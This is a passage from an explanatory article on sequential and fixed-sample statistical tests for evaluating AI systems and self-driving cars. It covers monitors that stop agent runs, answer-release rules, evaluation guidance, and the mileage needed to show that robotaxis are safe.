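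A pass takes longer to reach than a fail and is weaker evidence. Even if the model makes no mistakes once the budget has run out, the second e-process needs at least 17 observations to reach 20. With a threshold of 99%, it would need at least 299, as would any other test. A pass also shows only that this auditor did not settle on a failure mode, so a company that hires a weak auditor can get a pass with a valid 5% guarantee. In the chemistry experiment, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a planted weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass becomes evidence of general robustness as the budget grows, provided the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually if there is one.

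### Stopping a run that is going wrong

Some sequential tests evaluate a single run while it is in progress, whereas AgentAssay and the audits evaluate a whole system. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a second model that scores each step an agent takes. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. After each step, the test estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones, and stops the run if this ratio gets too high.

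The estimate comes from past runs with known outcomes. Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and a simple statistical model gives the current run a 20% chance of success. Its odds of failure are then 4 to 1, compared with 2 to 3 for a run we know nothing about, so the ratio is 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6.

If the ratio were exact, a limit of 1/α would keep the false-alarm rate below α. Because it is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest ratio each one reached, and choose a limit that few of the runs exceeded.

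This calibration is a fixed-sample test, and it uses the same formula as the zero-failure test to set the number of successful runs required. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues use, a false-alarm rate of 10% requires at least 49 successful runs, 5% requires at least 116, and 1% requires at least 765. With fewer successful runs for calibration, the method never stops a run.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematical and general questions. On one set, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones, well over the limit.

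The method can also reduce computation by stopping runs early when they seem likely to fail, although the benefit varies. On a set of mathematics problems, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes). Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy with the same number of tokens. The best result, keeping 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, is a clearer gain.

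The guarantee limits how often the test interrupts a good run, but not how often it lets a bad one continue, which matters more for safety. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, and they suggest detecting harmful runs as a future use. With a reliable agent, most alarms would be false. If 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches eight of them will also stop about 50 good runs.

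Such a test also does not show that the agent is safe, because a monitor's false-alarm rate can be controlled even when the agent fails in 30% of its runs.

### When to release an answer

Many AI systems repeatedly check and revise their answers, which gives a wrong answer many chances to pass an imperfect check. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a sequential test for deciding when to release an answer. The null hypothesis is that the system can't solve the task at all, so α limits the chance of releasing an answer to a task the system can't solve.

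The test compares each answer's score with a pool of scores from earlier wrong answers that scored well. If few of those wrong answers scored as high as the current answer, the evidence goes up. The system releases its answer when the evidence reaches 1/α, and gives no answer if the evidence hasn't reached that level after a set number of attempts.

Cho and Sun tested the rule on short programming tasks. A small language model wrote ten programs in a row for each task. The release rule used the number of tests each program passed out of 30, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The model solved 148 of the 178 tasks at least once and never solved the other 30. The table compares the rule with three simpler ones. One releases a program when the model seems confident, another when the score stops changing at a high level, and the third when a single score is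 high enough compared with the pool.

| Rule | Unsolved tasks with a release | Solved tasks with a release | Wrong programs among releases on solved tasks | Average attempt at release, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model seems confident | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| Single comparison, α = 20% | 6.7% | 99% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Sequential test, α = 20% | 3.3% | 80% | 0% | 4.3 |
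| Sequential test, α = 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| Sequential test, α = 5% | 0% | 74% | 0.9% | 7.2 |

At α = 10% or 5%, the single comparison never releases anything. Of the 170 wrong programs in the pool, 24 (14%) passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score is too common among wrong programs to meet either threshold. The sequential test avoids this problem by combining moderate evidence from several attempts.

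There were no false releases in 30 tasks, but that is a small sample. By the zero-failure calculation, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%, so the result just supports the 10% guarantee but not the 5% one.

A more serious problem is that successive programs for the same task tend to resemble each other. The guarantee assumes that if the system can't solve a task, a high score is no more likely on each new attempt than in the pool, whatever the earlier scores were. For one task, all ten programs were wrong, yet each passed 97% of the visible tests. About 21% of the pool had scored that well, so under this assumption ten such scores in a row should happen less than once in five million tries.

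Cho and Sun present this task as a success because the evidence reached only 5.5 after ten attempts, below the limit of 10 at α = 10%. But each attempt multiplied the evidence by 1.185, so the rule would have released a wrong program at attempt 14 had it continued. At α = 20% the limit is 5, which the evidence passed at attempt 10, and this task is almost certainly the one false release in the table. The test counts nearly the same evidence repeatedly, as with ten runs of one road scenario. E-valuator avoids this by calibrating on the highest ratio in each complete run, so similar scores within a run cause no problem.

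### How many runs do evaluators use?

Most published guidance on model evaluations assumes a fixed sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from an international network of government bodies whose members include the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends using a power analysis, the standard fixed-sample calculation, to set the number of test items where possible. It gives no minimum number and calls for balancing statistical power against the evaluator's budget.

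NAAIMES also recommends running each item several times, and starting with small runs to find bugs before running the full evaluation. Those small runs don't distort the final result if the tester leaves them out of it, but they become early looks at the data if the tester counts them and stops when the results look good. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another, and describes agreeing on the experiments before collecting data as best practice.

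The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents, of how a model tends to behave, or of how well its safeguards resist attack, though a safety verdict would most often be based on these.

The US agency NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same overall success rate can fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same 30% of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task.

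The Princeton researchers run each task five times. This separates those two agents well, but it can't establish that an agent is reliable on a particular task. An agent that fails on 10% of attempts still has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Another guide from the US standards agency NIST, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items, from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A tester who cares only about the benchmark can run every item, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the model's varying answers. A safety limit concerns the larger population. Running the same 200 items more often gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on those items, but it can't remove the uncertainty about questions outside the benchmark.

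### When is a fixed batch good enough?

If runs are cheap and a program can score them, a fixed batch is usually the better choice. In the AgentAssay experiment, the SPRT saved 22 cents per check, and the time lost waiting for each result before starting the next run would probably outweigh that saving. But in AgentAssay's worked example, where each run costs $10, the SPRT would save about 55 runs per scenario, or $27,500 over 50 scenarios. Checking the results in a few batches would keep much of that saving with less waiting.

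A tester who chooses cases in light of earlier results can't apply an ordinary fixed-sample test to all of them. But they can search freely for a suspicious group and then test it with a fixed batch of new cases. If the threshold is an 83% success rate and the model succeeds on 60% of cases in the group, 33 new cases are enough. The model fails the test if it gets ten or more wrong. The chance of that is 4% if its true success rate is exactly 83%, and 91% if it is 60%. An e-process on the same group takes about 20 cases on average and can also count evidence from the search.

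The e-process is worth the added complexity when an expert has to label every case, or when the tester wants to keep investigating new leads without setting aside a fresh batch of cases for each. Otherwise, searching first and confirming afterwards is easier to explain and nearly as efficient. If the tester confirms several groups, α has to be divided among them.

A badly chosen sequential test can also need far more samples than a fixed one. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of how often a model breaks a rule when answering a particular prompt. The tester samples answers until a confidence band around the observed rate lies entirely on one side of the limit. The band is valid whenever the tester stops, but it is equally wide for rare and common failures. With a 1% limit and 95% confidence, a model that never breaks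 the rule would pass only after about 32,300 answers, compared with 299 for the fixed zero-failure test.

Testers can plan a fixed number of runs before a model is released, but some other decisions have no fixed sample size. When a monitor can interrupt an agent, the number of steps in the run isn't known in advance. Similarly, nobody knows in advance when a model will change after its release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring released models with sequential alarms that react to sudden changes in safety or in how often the model refuses requests.

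## How are the tests used for driving systems, whose failures are very rare?

Driving on public roads has no natural end point at which to score a run, so vehicle testers usually count miles and replace the failure probability per run with a rate, such as deaths per 100 million miles. The tests work the same way, but some of these rates are so low that no company could drive the required distance before launch.

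### The required distance

ISO 21448 is an automotive standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken, for example because a sensor misreads a shadow. One of its annexes gives a formula for how far a car must drive without a hazardous event. The formula uses the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is R per mile, the probability that a car drives τ miles without an event is e^(−Rτ).

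Let A be the highest acceptable rate. A car exactly at this limit passes with probability e^(−Aτ), and setting this equal to the false-pass risk α gives

τ = −ln(α) ÷ A.

This is the zero-failure test in different units. With a limit of 0.01 per run and α = 5%, the formula gives 299.6, compared with 299 runs in the running example.

A Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats every rate from zero upwards as equally likely, gets the same distance. After τ miles without an event, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−Rτ), so the probability that the rate is above the limit is

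P(R > A) = ∫ from A to ∞ of e^(−Rτ) dR ÷ ∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−Rτ) dR = e^(−Aτ).

Betschinske and colleagues use the ISO formula as a frequentist test, but they trace it to Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian work on reactor software.

The table gives the required distance as a multiple of 1 ÷ A, the average distance between events for a car at the limit.

| Events allowed | 63% confidence (α = 37%) | 95% confidence (α = 5%) | 99% confidence (α = 1%) |
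|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 6.30 | 8.41 |

The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues write that it uses 67% and that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance, but 4.6 is the ratio between the distances for 99% and 63%. At 63% confidence, a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 37% of the time, so the test is weak for a safety function.

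### A baseline for emergency braking

Betschinske and colleagues apply the formula to automatic emergency braking, where the limit on needless braking comes from the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers. The tester divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The standard suggests using a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the limit stricter. The tester can also add a safety factor and correct for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

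Suppose this gives one collision per million kilometres. To pass at 95% confidence, the car must then drive three million kilometres without braking needlessly even once. If it fails, the developer may have to change the system, depending on how serious the event was, and then the test starts again from zero. Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending the test.

The benchmark is strict in one way, because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. If one in ten needless brakings did, the acceptable rate of needless braking would be ten times higher and the required distance would fall to 300,000 kilometres. No change of statistical test would shorten the distance nearly as much. But this reduction depends on the one-in-ten estimate, which the calculation treats as exact unless the tester adds a margin for uncertainty.

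A tester can also split a failure into steps. For example, emergency braking systems often predict a collision wrongly without going on to brake. The tester can estimate how often a wrong prediction leads to braking, and then test whether wrong predictions are rare enough. This can be faster than testing for needless braking directly, because wrong predictions are more common. The overall risk of error can be as high as the sum of the risks in the estimate and the test. Recordings from an older system could supply the estimate, but only if its wrong predictions resemble those of the new system.

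Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to reduce the driving distance, including simulation, selected scenarios and sequential tests. They find significant gaps or weaknesses in all of them and conclude that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### How many miles to match human drivers?

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the research organisation RAND. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used US rates for 2013 and 95% confidence throughout:

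| | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% better than humans is better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

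The first row follows from the ISO formula: 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, how safe they were with regard to deaths and injuries.

A sequential test would not have changed this conclusion. By Wald's formula, an SPRT with the same two rates and the same risks would take about 8.1 billion miles on average if the fleet is 20% better than human drivers. The fixed-sample test would take over 13 billion by a more exact calculation. The earlier figure of 11 billion is slightly too low because its formula understates how much the number of deaths varies in a fleet that is no better than human drivers. The SPRT would therefore save a lot of driving,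 but driving 8.1 billion miles before launch is still impossible.

Companies have since driven far more miles than RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars could, mostly by putting their cars into service. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. By the end of June, Waymo's figures for its five cities added up to 271 million. Waymo's fleet therefore drives about 50 million miles a quarter, more than twice what RAND's would drive in a year.

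For deaths, 271 million miles is still barely enough to support the easiest claim. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about three deaths over that distance. If a fleet had caused none, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. One death would raise this limit to 1.75, and two to 2.3. A fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would need more than 50 years to show that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

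Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support a strong conclusion about injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.75, so the true reduction is at least 87% if the human benchmark is right. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

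The benchmark may not be quite fair, because Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car can only injure people outside it, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. This may explain part of the reduction in injuries per mile.

A low average crash rate can also hide danger in particular situations. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Suppose such zones make up 0.1% of 271 million miles. If those 271,000 miles had passed without a serious event, we could conclude only that serious events there happen less than about once every 90,000 miles.

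Many companies prefer to test selected high-risk scenarios rather than accumulate miles. This can find more faults per test, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* warns that fixing more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. It cites a study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that matter most in use, because those faults occur most often.

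### Can the SPRT shorten the drive?

In 2024, Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri proposed the SPRT for testing driver assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues object to their choice of hypotheses. The proposed test compares a system exactly at the acceptable limit with a worse one, and decides only which of the two the tested system resembles more. This reduces the driving needed, but the false-pass guarantee covers only systems at least as bad as the worse one.

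Suppose the "bad" hypothesis is a system with twice the acceptable rate of events, and both error risks are 5%. By Wald's approximations, a system with a rate 20% above the limit then passes 82% of the time, and one 50% above it passes 42% of the time. The chance of passing falls to 5% only when the rate is double the limit. The running example avoids these high pass rates by using the limit itself as the "bad" hypothesis.

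Betschinske and colleagues then ask whether a correctly designed SPRT can pass a system sooner than the baseline test. Let r be the good rate divided by the limit. With Wald's limits, a system with k events passes after a distance of

[ln((1 − β) ÷ α) + k × ln(1 ÷ r)] ÷ [A × (1 − r)].

They set k = 1 and compare the result with the baseline distance, −ln(α) ÷ A. The SPRT is shorter only if

1 − β < r × αʳ.

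The right-hand side is largest when r = 1 ÷ ln(1/α), where it equals 1 ÷ (e × ln(1/α)). For α = 1% this is 8%, so β must exceed 92%. They conclude that the test would then be relatively likely to reject even good systems.

This condition applies to a system that has had one event. The baseline distance is for a system that has had none (k = 0), for which the condition is only 1 − β < αʳ. If the good rate is a tenth of the limit and α = 1%, any β above 37% satisfies this condition.

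But the saving isn't real in either case, because Wald's limits guarantee only that the false-pass risk is at most α ÷ (1 − β). In the extreme case, with β = 92%, that upper bound is 12.5%, compared with the nominal risk of 1%. The test passes a system that has driven 2.66 ÷ A without an event, and a system whose event rate is exactly A does so 7.0% of the time. Including passes after one or more events brings the false-pass risk to 7.9%. The false-fail risk is about 37%, much less than the nominal 92%. The drive is shorter because the test is much more lenient than its settings suggest.

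No valid test can pass a system with no events sooner than the baseline test does, for the same reason that none can pass the system in the running example before run 299. A valid SPRT takes slightly longer to pass such a system, but it can continue after an event. With r at one tenth, α = 5% and an upper limit of 1/α, a system passes after 3.33 ÷ A with no events, 5.89 ÷ A with one and 8.45 ÷ A with two. In the braking example, a car that brakes needlessly after 2.9 million kilometres fails the baseline test just before the end. Under the SPRT, it could still pass at 5.9 million kilometres with no further events. Betschinske and colleagues consider this ability to continue the main advantage of the SPRT. A fixed plan that allowed one event from the start would need only 4.7 million kilometres, but it would reject the car at the second event.

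### Can prior knowledge replace miles?

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter drive. With the Jeffreys prior, a drive of 1.92 ÷ A instead of 3.00 ÷ A is enough for 95% confidence, but only because the prior favours low rates. They recommend the flat prior on the principle of indifference, under which someone who knows nothing about a quantity should treat all its values as equally likely.

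This principle is a weak reason for the recommendation, because a tester could just as well be indifferent about the average distance between events. A flat prior on that distance puts almost all its weight on extremely long distances, so the car would pass before driving a mile. The recommendation is still sensible, because a flat prior on the rate also keeps the false-pass risk at α.

Developers usually know something before road testing begins, for example that a simple backup system can stop the car if the main software fails. But they can rarely justify a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then finds which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest posterior confidence.

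In its main example, the assessor wants 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The assessor states two beliefs:

- There is a 90% chance that the developers have reached their goal of a death rate 100 times lower than this.
- No car can have a rate below one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or engine can always fail.

If the car has caused no deaths, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where it takes the most miles to show that a car is unsafe. Let θ be the confidence in the goal, ε the goal, p the limit and c the required confidence. The number of miles without a death is then approximately

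n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − ε).

If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the system meets the goal (θ = 90%), the method requires 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With θ = 10%, it requires 476 million. The method requires fewer miles than RAND's calculation only if θ is at least 49%.

The 69 million miles without a death only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so a regulator who doesn't share the prior belief would learn little from the test. The method guards against hidden assumptions in the rest of the prior, but it can't test whether the 90% is justified. It also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal.

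After a single death, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the flat prior requires 435 million. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest possible rate, one death in 10¹⁵ miles, instead of at the goal. A death would be so unlikely for such a car that observing one strongly favours the unsafe alternative. The result therefore depends on the lowest possible rate, which had no effect before the death. If that rate were one death in 10¹¹ miles, about 710 million miles would be enough.

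The worst prior also depends on the question being asked. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that the worst prior for confidence in a limit can give too optimistic an estimate of the average death rate, and vice versa. So an assessor who wants a cautious answer to a new question has to work out the worst prior again.

### Miles from an earlier software version

ISO 21448 allows a shorter drive based on experience with similar systems. Betschinske and colleagues object that there is no standard way to turn such experience into a prior, and that even a small software change can greatly alter a system's behavior.

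*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates how much an old version's miles are worth. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence under the beliefs above. The assessor is fairly confident, but not certain, that version B is at least as safe. The method again takes the worst prior that fits these beliefs:

| Confidence that B is at least as safe as A | Further miles that B must drive without a death |
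|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles to the testing required. With a doubt of 20%, version B needs more miles than version A did, even though A's record is available. This is because the assessor has stated only that B is probably no worse than A, and has not stated any direct belief that B meets the engineering goal. If the engineering arguments for A apply equally to B, the assessor could start again with the original 90% belief and would need only 69 million miles.

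Beyond a certain point, each additional safe mile driven by the old version, A, can increase the distance that the new version, B, must drive before approval. This happens in the worst case, where the 20% doubt consists of situations in which A is almost perfect and B is just above the limit. A longer safe record for A makes it more probable that A is almost perfect, without showing that B is equally good.

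Developers sometimes point to a falling trend instead, such as safety drivers taking control less often over time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues that drivers may intervene less because they have come to trust the car too much. The latest version, which will carry the passengers, could also be more dangerous than the one before it, even when the trend across many versions is falling.

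### When should a manufacturer test?

A manufacturer also has to decide how much to test at a time, and whether to continue after a bad result. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Each test is a fixed driving distance, and the state is the number of tests so far and the number of hazardous events in them. Each quarter, the manufacturer chooses how many more tests to do. It receives a reward if the posterior probability that the event rate is below the limit reaches a threshold such as 95%, and a penalty for every event during testing.

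The model computes the best plan backwards. It first calculates the best number of tests in the last quarter for every possible state. It then uses the value of those states to find the best choice in the quarter before, and so on back to the first.

If the manufacturer has only one quarter left and the observed event rate is above the limit, it should nearly always stop testing. Further tests are worthwhile only if approval is worth at least 1,800 times as much as avoiding one hazardous event. This ratio is 350 for a required confidence of 90% and about 25,000 for 99%. With several quarters left, continuing can make sense despite a poor record, particularly if there have been few tests so far or the manufacturer expects to improve the system. Patient manufacturers test in more situations but run fewer tests at a time. In the model, a manufacturer that valued future rewards as highly as immediate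 ones tested in 13% of undecided states and ran an average of 2.2 tests per state, compared with 9% and 3.2 for one that halved the value of future rewards each quarter.

Morton and colleagues also examine how experience from simulation or a similar system changes the amount of testing required. The amount falls if that experience suggests an event rate of half the limit, and always rises if it suggests a rate exactly at the limit. At 90% of the limit, the amount falls if the manufacturer trusts the experience strongly, but rises if the trust is only moderate. Moderate trust leaves a substantial probability that the rate is just above the limit, so more testing is needed.

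The model includes no penalty for releasing an unsafe system, so it describes how a manufacturer can win approval, not whether the system deserves it. Its basic version also starts from a very lenient prior. If the limit is an average of one event per test, a system with one event in three tests has a 95% posterior probability of meeting it. But a system exactly at the limit has a 20% chance of having one event or none in three tests, and letting the manufacturer choose when to stop can raise the risk of a false pass further. A regulator who sets a posterior threshold should therefore calculate how often an unsafe system would pass if the manufacturer scheduled the tests to its own advantage.
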